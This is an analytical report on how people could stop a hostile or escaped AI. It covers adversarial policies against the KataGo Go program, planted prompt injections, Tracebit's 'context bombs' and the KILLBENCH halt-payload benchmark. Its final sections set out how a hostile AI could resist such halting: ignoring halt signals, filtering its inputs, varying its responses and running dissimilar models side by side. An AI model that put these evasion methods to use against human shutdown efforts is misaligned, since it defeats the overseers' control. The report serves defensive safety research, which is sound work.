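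Attackers can try to escape notice by sending fewer queries, spreading them over more sources and a longer time, or making them less alike. But slower querying delays the attack, and inputs that lie further apart give a poorer estimate of the slope. Developing most of the attack on a proxy requires fewer queries to the target, because attackers then send it only the few payloads that looked best.

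A hostile AI could stop reading a source it suspected or warn its other copies, though it can't close its opponents' accounts as a company can. It would first have to notice the pattern of attempts, and a copy that starts each task with an empty context remembers no earlier attempts unless its harness records them. The July agents had a shared message board, so one agent could in principle have warned many others.

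### Attacking a superhuman Go program

Attackers have used unlimited queries to defeat a system that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

The target was KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and its search uses the network to look ahead. KataGo's developers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of future positions it examines before each move. With more than about 128 visits, KataGo is better than any human.

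#### What the adversary needed

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. In the terms used here, it had query access with scores and no limit on the number of queries. KataGo stayed the same throughout, so anything the adversary learned about it remained true.

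KataGo had learned Go by playing against itself. The adversary played against KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could search for moves that this opponent would answer badly.

The adversary began with random weights and would have learned little from playing KataGo at full strength, because it would have lost almost every game. The researchers therefore started it against an early, weak version and moved it on to stronger ones as it improved. They then increased KataGo's search in stages, up to 131,072 visits per move. They had the earlier versions because KataGo's developers publish checkpoints from throughout its training. The developer of a hostile AI could train an adversary the same way if it had kept checkpoints, but outsiders would rarely have them.

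After about 92,000 games, the first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained learned to trick KataGo into passing when that ended the game in the adversary's favour. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but in only 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits. A rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early defeated the attack completely.

The researchers trained another adversary with this rule in force. It played about 1.01 million games, fewer than 2% of the number KataGo played in its training, but used 14% as much computing, because games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of computing to generate. An earlier version, with 7.6% as much computing as KataGo's training, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

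The number of queries was higher than these game counts, since the adversary queried KataGo's network many times before each move. At one game an hour, a million games would take about 115 years.

#### How it won

The adversary's second strategy is to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group of stones. The adversary then encircles KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures it, and KataGo loses so many points that it loses the game. A human player would see the danger and could easily prevent it, but KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before.

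The adversary still won most games when KataGo searched far more deeply than it needs to beat the best humans. These results are for the version of KataGo without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on expensive home computers. Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

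The adversary learned to exploit KataGo without becoming good at Go in general. After more than 2,300 games on a public server, it ranked at about the level of a novice, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it. Human attackers might therefore be able to defeat a hostile AI without matching its general ability, though they would need a comparable chance to practise.

#### A person repeats the attack

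One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without computer help during play. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS server, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional player would almost never lose to anyone.

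He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the attack against several more Go programs, including the commercial program FineArt.

The human player needed far less access than the adversary had used. He did not run the target's network, see its scores or play many practice games against it. But he relied on a weakness that the adversary had found through a million games, and that KataGo's many users had apparently never exploited in the three years since its release. Someone who has one system to practise on can therefore find a weakness that other people, with no special access, can use against related systems.

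#### Other Go programs without retraining

When the researchers tried the adversary on other programs without retraining it, it won far less often. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games (6.1%) and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 (3.5%). Even a few wins by a novice-level player are significant, since the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves, which often differed from the moves its new opponents made.

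The same problem appeared between versions of KataGo. As the first adversary kept training against the latest network, its win rate against an older network fell to about 22%. Wang and colleagues conclude that different saved versions have their own weaknesses.

The human expert had more success against other programs than the adversary did, probably because he understood the idea and could adapt it to each opponent. Training a new adversary against the new target can also restore the win rate. According to Wang and colleagues, another group used a similar method against a copy of the Go program AlphaZero and won 65% of games at 800 visits. The copy's strength was probably between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the world champion.

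### Three defences that new adversaries beat

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring was forming. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against this network, it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

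Tseng and colleagues then attacked networks that had more than twice as much of this training. Fine-tuning the old adversary brought its win rate back up from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing that the defence had used. They also trained an adversary that found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network's input includes which moves this rule forbids, so a lack of that information is unlikely to explain the mistake.

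The second defence repeated the cycle of attack and repair nine times. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the repaired program. KataGo learned to beat every earlier adversary almost all the time. But the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much computing as the final defended program.

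Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played against the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% of the defended program's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so nine rounds of repair had made the program considerably harder for a new adversary to exploit.

The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. Some people suspected this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it just short of superhuman. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without retraining, and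 a fine-tuned one won 78%.

The table gives the results of new adversaries against each defended program:

| Defended program | New adversary's method | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
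| After nine rounds of repair | Ring, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. People see little difference between them and can handle them all about equally well, but each repaired program had learned to handle mostly the ones it had seen. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is responsible, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore positions that none of the copies would create.

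#### Later results

A newer design has made more progress against the ring. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the attack's success rate was 23.91% against this network, compared with 70.44% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth.

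This is a much weaker test than the ones above, because Ju and colleagues measured the network against existing attacks and did not train a new adversary against it. KataGo's first repaired networks also did well against the old adversary, but then lost to a retrained one.

KataGo has improved since Tseng and colleagues attacked it. Its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026, almost two years after the last one they tested, so the exact win rates they reported may not apply to the new networks. But the earlier results give little reason to assume that greater strength alone has removed the weakness, since KataGo was already much better than any human when it lost.

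### Why practice on a frozen copy may not carry over

In all the Go experiments, the target stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing compared with finding a new one. In the nine-round defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as repairing KataGo. If a hostile AI noticed a failed attack and trained against it, a payload that took human attackers months to develop could become useless after one attempt.

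*GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacking language model together with the models that defend against it. When the attacker found a strategy, the defenders learned to resist it, and the attacker had to find another. Human attackers would face the same problem if a hostile AI could repair itself between attempts, and they would have far fewer attempts than a training run allows.

The AI might also escape a payload by accident. The Go project's page on *Iterated adversarial training* reports that changing one KataGo setting, which affects when it passes, defeated an adversary. The researchers say they would probably have found a different adversary if they had trained with the new setting from the start. But people attacking a hostile AI may not know that a setting has changed until their payload fails.

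Practising on many altered copies could help, as it did with the jailbreaks designed to survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't guarantee a payload that works on all of them. In *GPT-Red*, an attacker given several defending models at once tended to look for each one's particular weaknesses instead of settling on a single attack that worked on all of them.

Go also makes an attack easy to deliver. KataGo has to take account of every stone its opponent plays and reply. The adversary sees each reply immediately and learns at the end of the game whether it has won. A hostile AI could ignore its opponents' actions, and they might never find out how it interpreted the ones it did consider.

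Practice on a frozen copy would therefore carry over best early in case B, before the escaped AI has changed its weights or learned of any attack. Against a changed or unfamiliar AI, the expert who beat several Go programs is a better example to follow than the adversary he learned from. Attackers would want to understand a weakness well enough to vary how they exploit it, because an exact sequence of inputs may stop working after a small change to the target.

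## Planting text where the AI will read it

An AI agent has to read material from its environment to act. It opens files and reads the output of its commands when it breaks into a network, and it loads pages when it uses a website. Anyone who controls some of this material can put a payload in it, even without having the model's weights or being able to query the model.

Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. They usually study it as a threat to useful agents, such as an email assistant that finds a hidden instruction in a message and sends private data to a stranger. It works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, web pages and command output as one stream of tokens, and relies only on learned habits to decide which of them to obey. Human attackers can use the same weakness to make a hostile AI stop.

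Most payloads of this kind are readable sentences, so people can write them by hand. They depend on what the text means to the model, whereas a GCG string depends on details of the weights. The same sentences may therefore work on models from several developers.

A planted payload can fail because the model never reads it, or because the model reads it but doesn't follow it. Whether the model reads it depends partly on the harness. Some harnesses turn a web page into an outline of its text and buttons, which can include text that human visitors don't see. Others give the model only a screenshot, which leaves out hidden text.

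### The first tests

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented an early defence of this kind, Mantis, in 2024. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) describes it as a set of decoy services with instructions planted in them. Mantis's designers tested it in three hacking scenarios, aiming to disrupt the intruding AI but not necessarily to stop it running. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) also proposes defences that a network's owner sets up in advance to use the weaknesses of language models against hacking agents.

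AI agents that do security work were easy to redirect with planted instructions. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that all 14 variants of the attack succeeded, but that a four-layer defence stopped every one. The first result therefore applies to agents whose operators had not prepared for the attack.

### Context bombs

The security company Tracebit sells canaries, which are decoy files and passwords that alert a network's owner when someone reads them. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (July 2026) reported on a decoy that could also stop an AI intruder. A context bomb is a short text, hidden in the decoy, about a subject that AI companies try to keep their models away from. Even if the agent has been willing to hack, reading this text triggers a safeguard meant for dangerous requests from users, and the model refuses to continue or the company hosting it cuts off the session.

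Tracebit built a test account on Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing platform, with about 300 resources and security mistakes that opened ten routes of attack. It tested agents running on five models: Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each agent received access keys with few privileges and was told to act like a security tester and do as much as it could without destroying anything. There were 152 runs, some in an account with no decoy and others in an account with one.

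Agents gained full administrator access in 57% of the clean runs and 5% of the runs with a context bomb. The share of runs in which they also left themselves a way back in fell from 36% to 1%, and the share in which they completed at least one of the ten routes fell from 91% to 15%.

The most effective text differed by model family. Text about dangerous biological subjects stopped the two Western models. Without it, Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed at least one route in 90%. With it, both rates fell to zero. For the Chinese models, Tracebit used text in Chinese about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. GLM's rate of administrator access fell from 64% to 6%. The share of runs in which DeepSeek completed a route fell from 100% to 13%, and Kimi's fell from 80% to 22%. People who have identified the hostile AI's family could therefore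 choose a better text, and others could plant several decoys with different texts.

A text that makes a model refuse when sent on its own often has no effect in the middle of a break-in. By then the model has read tens of thousands of tokens, and the payload is a tiny part of its context. Tracebit first tried its candidate texts on agents doing routine administration in a small simulated account, discarded most of the texts, and moved the rest to the full test. It often got better results by surrounding the sensitive subject with urgent warnings or fake formatting. A developer testing payloads on a retained copy of the weights would need to use equally long and realistic contexts.

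#### Delivery in Tracebit's tests

Intruders look for passwords and keys, so people can guess what they will open. In the July tests, no agent completed a route without setting off a decoy alert. Some of the remaining successes happened because an agent finished a smaller step before reaching the decoy. In November, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reported 59 runs of ARTEX, an attack framework that others had already begun to modify. Every run touched a decoy, most within five minutes.

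These are good results for delivery, but they apply only inside an account that already contains decoys. They don't help people reach an AI that is running on a rented server or breaking into someone else's network.

#### How much weight the July results can bear

The clean account contained no decoy, so the comparison combines the effect of the text with the effect of having a decoy. The decoy alone probably explains little of the drop, because in Tracebit's previous study, ordinary decoys gave about eight minutes' warning while the agents kept working (Cox, 2026, *Context bombs*).

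Each model also had few runs, about 15 in each condition if Tracebit divided the 152 runs evenly. An agent that succeeded 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row, so the zeros for Opus and Gemini don't mean the text always works.

Tracebit also has a commercial interest in the result, because it has added context bombs to its product. It designed the test, wrote the payloads and scored the runs. It published the payloads so other people can check them, but no independent replication seems to have followed. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What is context bombing, a new AI defence technique* both relay Tracebit's findings.

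The Indian Express quotes Tracebit's chief executive, Andy Smith, as saying that agents keep refusing once the text is in their context. If so, an agent would have difficulty recovering from a context bomb. The bomb would not affect another copy that starts with an empty context, so an operator with many copies could send the next one.

### Decoys that waste the AI's time

Tracebit's next study, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs* (October 2026), moved away from refusals. It tested nine techniques on seven models, with a limit of two hours per run. Most of the techniques give the agent something useless to do, such as cracking a series of encrypted files or waiting for a slow password-recovery service. In one run, a decoy service gave 825 pages containing the same six fragments to GLM.

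This time the baseline account contained ordinary decoys, which removes the main problem with the July comparison. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91% and made successful attacks up to 23 times as expensive. With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran for nearly nine times as long and completed fewer than half as many objectives.

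One technique used a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys. Some agents believed it and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. This kind of attack seemed most promising for people with only a proxy. But the model Astra reached its objectives sooner when the report was present, possibly because the report drew attention to the real targets.

OpenAI recommended decoys of this kind after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, quoted by Tracebit, the company said that an agent works more slowly when it is unsure whether a stolen password will set off an alarm. The delay helps only if people use it, for example to replace the real passwords or shut down the account.

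### KILLBENCH

Lee and colleagues at POSTECH, a South Korean university, ran the most systematic test of whether planted text can halt an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, contains 550 malicious prompts for agents that use websites. The prompts cover eight kinds of task, including collecting personal data, harassing people and scanning a site for security holes. They rewrote each request in ten styles of jailbreak because many models would otherwise have refused at the start and never reached the planted text.

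Lee and colleagues put the payload on the second page of every run and used one harness that always passed it to the model, so any agent that reached that page would read it. The results therefore measure only whether agents complied after reading the payload. The same payloads would succeed less often against agents that might never visit the page.

#### The four payloads

The handwritten payload is a fake message from the platform's safety system ordering the agent to stop. The legal warning cites real American, British and European laws and says automated visitors have no permission to use the site. The GCG payload is a string of odd tokens that the researchers optimised to make a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, refuse.

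The researchers developed the fourth payload, AutoGuard, by trial and error on other models. A language model proposed a text, an agent encountered it while attempting a malicious task, and another model judged whether the agent had stopped. The first model then revised the text. After collecting 100 texts that had worked at least once, the researchers used an algorithm that keeps trying the candidates and favours those that do well. It chose the text that worked best across several models and all ten jailbreak styles. None of those models appeared in the final test, so AutoGuard is a transfer attack that uses readable text.

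AutoGuard is designed to convince the model that its task is not authorised, whereas the handwritten payload mainly relies on the model obeying an order.

#### How often the agents stopped

Lee and colleagues count a halt when the agent stops as soon as it meets the payload, before doing anything harmful. They then leave out runs in which the model refused before reaching it:

conditional halt rate = halts on reading the payload / (1 − refusals before reading it)

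With the handwritten payload, for example, an ordinary GPT-5.2 agent halted in 72.4% of all runs and had already refused in 25.1%. Its conditional halt rate, which counts only the runs it had not already refused, was about 97% (72.4 / 74.9).

The researchers tested four types of agent. The ordinary agent reads pages as text, and the multimodal agent also uses images. Both used Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. The third type used the same four models with a system prompt that told them to ignore any halt signal on a page. The fourth used an alignment-stripped version of Qwen3.5. The table gives average conditional halt rates.

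| Agent | Handwritten | AutoGuard | Legal warning | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.9% | 56.8% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Multimodal | 70.7% | 70.0% | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Told to ignore halt signals | 7.7% | 16.4% | 6.9% | 3.4% |
| Alignment-stripped | 36.4% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Mean over all 13 combinations of agent and model | 46.3% | 47.1% | 22.6% | 3.7% |

The difference of less than one point between AutoGuard and the handwritten payload means little, because the researchers ran each combination only once. A person who writes a good fake system message can apparently do about as well as an automated search. More importantly, both texts worked on models from several developers, probably because developers all train their models to follow system messages and decline unauthorised work.

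The conditional halt rate varied widely by model, averaging 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma 4 across all payloads and agent types. Even the two best payloads stopped the ordinary Gemma agent only 20% to 22% of the time. Human attackers who don't know which model they face could therefore find that most of the text they plant doesn't stop it.

Some halts may be refusals that would have happened without the payload. Without a payload, GPT-5.2 finished only 37.8% of the malicious tasks, and Qwen3.6 finished 60.5%. The Qwen3.6 figures are also hard to reconcile, because the ordinary agent finished 91% of its tasks when the nearly useless GCG payload was on the page. The evidence from Grok 4.3 is clearer, since it finished 92.7% of the tasks without a payload, while the ordinary Grok agent finished only 10% with the handwritten payload.

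#### Why the GCG payload failed

In the main test, the GCG string was used on models it had not been optimised for, and it sat in the middle of a web page whose surrounding text kept changing. Lee and colleagues removed both disadvantages by testing it on Llama 3.1 8B in the context they had used to optimise it, where it halted 14.0% of runs. The rate fell to 2.4% when they changed the type of task and to 3.0% when they changed the model.

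This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a retained copy of the weights, because the string usually failed to stop even a matching model in a matching context. But the test covered only one string and one small model, and Lee and colleagues suggest that searching over realistic page contexts or several models might work better. The white-box jailbreaks that survived fine-tuning also used more elaborate methods than GCG alone. For now, it makes sense for a developer with the weights to test readable payloads on its copy as well as searching over tokens.

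#### Agents that expect a halt signal

Telling an agent to ignore halt signals removed most of the payloads' effect. On Grok 4.3, the handwritten payload's halt rate over all runs fell from 85% to 6%, and AutoGuard's fell from 71% to 31%. AutoGuard kept more of its effect, perhaps because an agent that ignores orders to halt can still respond to a reason for halting.

This is the most discouraging result in KILLBENCH for human attackers, because the person running the agent can add such an instruction in a minute, without access to the weights. The instruction may also hinder the agent, though. Cox reports that in Tracebit's earlier tests, agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to do the worst damage. A suspicious agent may ignore a planted order but still waste time doubting real passwords.

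#### Alignment-stripped agents

The stripped version of Qwen3.5 never declined a task on its own, and it finished 99.4% of its tasks with the GCG payload on the page. When it halted with another payload on the page, that is therefore good evidence that the payload worked. The handwritten payload stopped it at once in 36% of runs and later in another 19%. AutoGuard stopped it at once in 39% and later in another 14%. The legal warning stopped it in 0.2%.

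Lee and colleagues think this is because stripping removes a model's tendency to refuse what its user asks, but leaves its tendency to follow text that looks like a message from the developer. The legal warning depends on the model's respect for the law, which stripping also seems to remove.

AutoGuard's 39% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had developed the payload on three of the eight kinds of task, and almost all of its success came from those:

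| Kinds of task | Handwritten | AutoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Three used to develop AutoGuard | 45% | 68% |
| Five others | 26% | 6% |

Both payloads worked less well on the five other kinds, but AutoGuard lost far more of its effect. The ordinary Qwen3.6 agent shows a similar pattern, so the problem is not limited to stripped models. People facing a stripped AI on an unfamiliar task would have done better with the handwritten text, which stopped it about a quarter of the time.

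In September 2026, Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version whose refusals the company Blackfrost AI had removed. The July texts stopped neither model, so their failure doesn't show what effect removing the refusals had. A new payload that used a forged instruction to tell the agent to halt stopped both models in initial tests. This agrees with KILLBENCH.

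#### Limits of the benchmark

KILLBENCH covers only agents that use websites. An agent that runs commands on a server reads different material and may treat planted text differently, though Tracebit's tests suggest that such agents can be stopped too. The researchers measured whether the agent stopped, but did not check whether it would have caused harm by continuing. A language model decided which steps counted as refusals, and it agreed well with a human reviewer on a sample of 100 steps.

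A deeper problem with using either group's results to predict how a hostile AI would behave is that none of the agents was pursuing a goal of its own. The agents in KILLBENCH were following a user's malicious request, and Tracebit's were following an instruction to test security. A payload that persuades an agent that its user has no authority gives an obedient model a reason to stop, but it might have much less effect on an AI that doesn't care whether anyone has authorised it.

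### Harm to benign agents

A text that stops a hostile AI may also stop other AIs that read it. Lee and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.2 agents attempt 250 harmless tasks on websites containing the payloads. The halt rates below are for GPT-5.2 on the malicious tasks, averaged over three types of agent. They include runs in which the model refused before reading the payload.

| Payload | Malicious runs halted | Benign tasks completed |
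|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 78.66% |
| Handwritten | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| AutoGuard | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Legal warning | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| GCG | 6.12% | 48.39% |

The handwritten payload and the legal warning stopped almost all useful work, as expected, since both are instructions to stop that apply to every agent, whatever its task. AutoGuard preserved more, but it still cut completed tasks by nearly three-quarters. The researchers think it is slightly more selective because it tries to make the agent judge its task. The GCG string halted few malicious runs but still lowered benign performance by 30 points, so strange text on a page can disrupt an agent's work without making it stop on purpose.

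The harm depends mostly on where people put the text. On the front page of a popular site, it would stop shopping assistants, search tools and agents that help disabled users. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the text to pages where misuse does the most damage, such as account settings, payments and bulk downloads. A decoy password inside a private network is safer still. Tracebit argues that an agent fixing a fault will usually read only the password it needs, while an intruder tends to read them all. A network's owner could also choose a text that affects only models the owner doesn't use.

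These precautions reduce the risk but do not remove it. Tracebit selected its context bombs partly by trying them on agents doing routine administration, so a harmless agent that opened the decoy might well stop. Investigators of an intrusion could run into the same problem. Safety filters on commercial models had already blocked Hugging Face's investigators when they submitted attack code, and a context bomb copied into the records could also trigger such filters.

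In an emergency, people might accept a lot of disruption to stop a dangerous AI. They would find it much harder to justify leaving such text across the public web for years in case one appeared, especially if a small change to the AI's instructions could make it ignore the text.

### What would still work on an exfiltrated model

A stolen model can lose its safeguards in two stages. Tracebit's September article distinguishes the filters a hosting company runs around a model from the refusals trained into its weights. The filters aren't in the weight files, so a stolen copy running on the thieves' own machines lacks them from the start. The refusals remain until someone removes them, which a commercial customer can't do to a closed model such as Opus, but someone who had stolen the weights could.

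Context bombs that depend on a hosting company's filter would therefore stop working as soon as the model escaped. This could affect much of the July result, because Tracebit later described those texts as a way to trigger the filters, and its illustration of a DeepSeek run shows the service returning an error and the run ending. The tests didn't distinguish halts caused by filters from halts caused by the models' own refusals, so we can't calculate how many would still occur after an escape. If most of Opus's halts came from its training, a stolen copy would remain vulnerable for a while.

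The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without such filters even on OpenAI's own servers, so a context bomb in Hugging Face's systems would have had to make the model itself refuse.

Once someone also removes the model's refusals, text about forbidden subjects can no longer trigger them. KILLBENCH suggests that legal warnings would fail almost completely too. A forged instruction has a better chance, because a model must follow instructions to be useful as an agent, and thieves could not remove that ability without ruining the model. They could, however, tell it to ignore halt signals. Lee and colleagues did not test an agent that had lost its refusals and been given that order, and the two changes together might leave planted text with very little effect.

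Stripping may also make the AI a worse hacker. Across 82 runs in total, Tracebit's stripped agents gained administrator access 2.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the original Qwen, which fits one success in 43 runs and eight in 39. The stripped agents also took more than twice as long to reach their first serious action. But the stripped release came with its own system prompt, and Tracebit says it can't attribute the results to stripping alone because the set-ups differed.

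Decoys that waste time or hide the real targets should still work on an AI stripped of its filters and refusals, because it would still want something and be unable to tell easily whether it had found it. Decoys would not stop an exfiltrated AI, and they could affect it only where people had set them up in advance. But they could make each break-in take more time and resources, and set off an alarm while it was happening.

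## How the AI could defend itself

Most of the agents in these tests had no protection against planted text. A hostile AI, or the people running it, could expect such text and prepare for it. Some preparation takes very little effort. In KILLBENCH, one instruction to ignore halt signals removed most of the payloads' effect. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that exposed 19 models to instructions planted in their surroundings, found that protective instructions worked better than any other single defence it tested, though their effect on ordinary work varied between models. Stronger defences burden the AI more, and most work only against attackers with certain kinds of access.

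### Restricting what the AI reads

A payload can't change which actions an AI takes if the part of the system that chooses them never reads it. Some agent designs come close to this by having the model first plan its steps from its operator's instructions alone. Outside material can then supply details, such as a date or an address, but can't add or change steps. *The Attacker Moves Second* left these designs out of its tests because attacks on them would have been bound to fail on most of the test tasks.

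This defence works even against people who hold the AI's weights, because the quality of the payload makes no difference. But such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much work an agent can do.

Reading less would hinder a hostile AI mainly when it was breaking into computers, because an intruder can't plan a whole break-in before seeing the network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took thousands of actions, and an agent doing such work has to choose each command based on the result of the last. An AI with a fixed plan could still do routine jobs, such as copying files to a rented server. An AI that only wanted to stay hidden would lose little by reading almost nothing. People would struggle to reach it, but it would do less harm while it hid.

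The AI could compromise by having a separate copy of itself read untrusted material and pass on only short answers of a fixed type, such as a number or "yes". An order in the material then wouldn't reach the main system, but false information still could. If the copy wrongly reports that a decoy file contains passwords, the main system will act on the report. The AI needs information about the world to act in it, so blocking orders would limit it less than blocking information.

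### Filtering inputs with a second model

A filter is a model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested four of them on AgentDojo, a set of office and travel tasks in which messages or files may contain planted instructions. An automated search rewrote the planted text up to 800 times per scenario. The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed and in how many attack scenarios the search eventually succeeded.

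| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 72% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 77% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 61% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 42% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 54% | 49% |

PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but it also cut the number of tasks that Gemini completed by almost half. A hostile AI with such a filter would often ignore files it needed. The three filters with published designs are small models, so they take little computing power to run.

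The search had access to each filter's verdict and confidence. Human attackers would have this information only if they had a copy of the filter, so an AI that built its own filter after escaping would make their work harder. But many of the successful payloads presented the planted task as a routine office procedure, which a filter can't easily block without also blocking harmless text. A filter would be more useful against the odd token strings that GCG produces. *INFUSE* found that filters designed for chatbots did poorly on text planted in an agent's surroundings.

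The AI could also check its own outputs with ordinary program code. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an attacker that learned from its failures and tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a program that checked each answer before sending it, which let no secret through in 15,000 attacks. Such a program can work well when its rules can define what to look for, so a hostile AI could block a shutdown command this way. But it couldn't write a rule that recognises every bad decision, such as spending a day on a worthless file.

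### Varying its responses

A hostile AI could deliberately vary its responses to the same input. This mainly hinders people with only query access, because they learn by comparing responses. Averaging n responses reduces random variation by a factor of √n, so if the AI makes its responses ten times as variable, attackers need about 100 times as many queries to detect the same difference. People who hold the weights and know how the AI varies its responses can simulate the variation and search for a payload that works on average.

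An AI becomes less competent if it sometimes picks a worse action for the sake of variety. It could randomly alter its inputs instead. Randomised smoothing, a 2019 defence for image classifiers, runs the classifier on many altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, which multiplies the computing by the number of copies. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the alterations have to suit the attack, and the defender may not know in advance what the attack will be.

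The AI could paraphrase all text before reading it. But paraphrasing can lower performance, and attackers may find a text whose paraphrase contains the attack. It would also be a poor choice for an AI that is breaking into computer systems, because the AI would need the exact text of passwords.

A defence called MELON runs the same model twice on the same material. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the model still takes the same actions, planted text probably caused them. The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past MELON on Llama 3.3 70B 76% of the time without using knowledge of the defence. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked and could write text that asked for an action only during the real task. A hostile AI would therefore gain something by keeping such a defence secret,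 but most of the attacks in this test worked without that knowledge. MELON also cut the share of tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 58%.

### Running unlike models side by side

The AI could have two different models read the same material and act only when they agree. Suppose a payload works on each model 20% of the time. It would work on both 4% of the time if the models' weaknesses are unrelated, but could work on both 20% of the time if they share the same weakness.

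Real attacks fall between these extremes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions for agents running on 13 models. Some general strategies worked on several families of model and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. But at least 95 attacks that succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen failed on every closed model, so using one of the closed models as a second model would have stopped them. Participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model before trying it on another, so the results may overstate how well an unchanged attack transfers.

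Using dissimilar models works best against attackers who have the weights of, or a proxy for, only one of them. It at least doubles the computing required, and the AI needs a second model capable enough to judge its work. An escaped AI could download one, but a poor choice would add little protection. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found that the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash had remarkably little resistance to planted instructions.

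Requiring two models to agree before the AI acts also creates a new way to halt it. Attackers would need to fool only one of the models, because the system does nothing while they disagree.

### Adversarial training

An AI with access to its own weights could run white-box attacks on itself and train on the results. Most human attackers would have less access. After that training, payloads that people had designed on an earlier version could stop working, though anyone who obtained the new weights could search for new ones.

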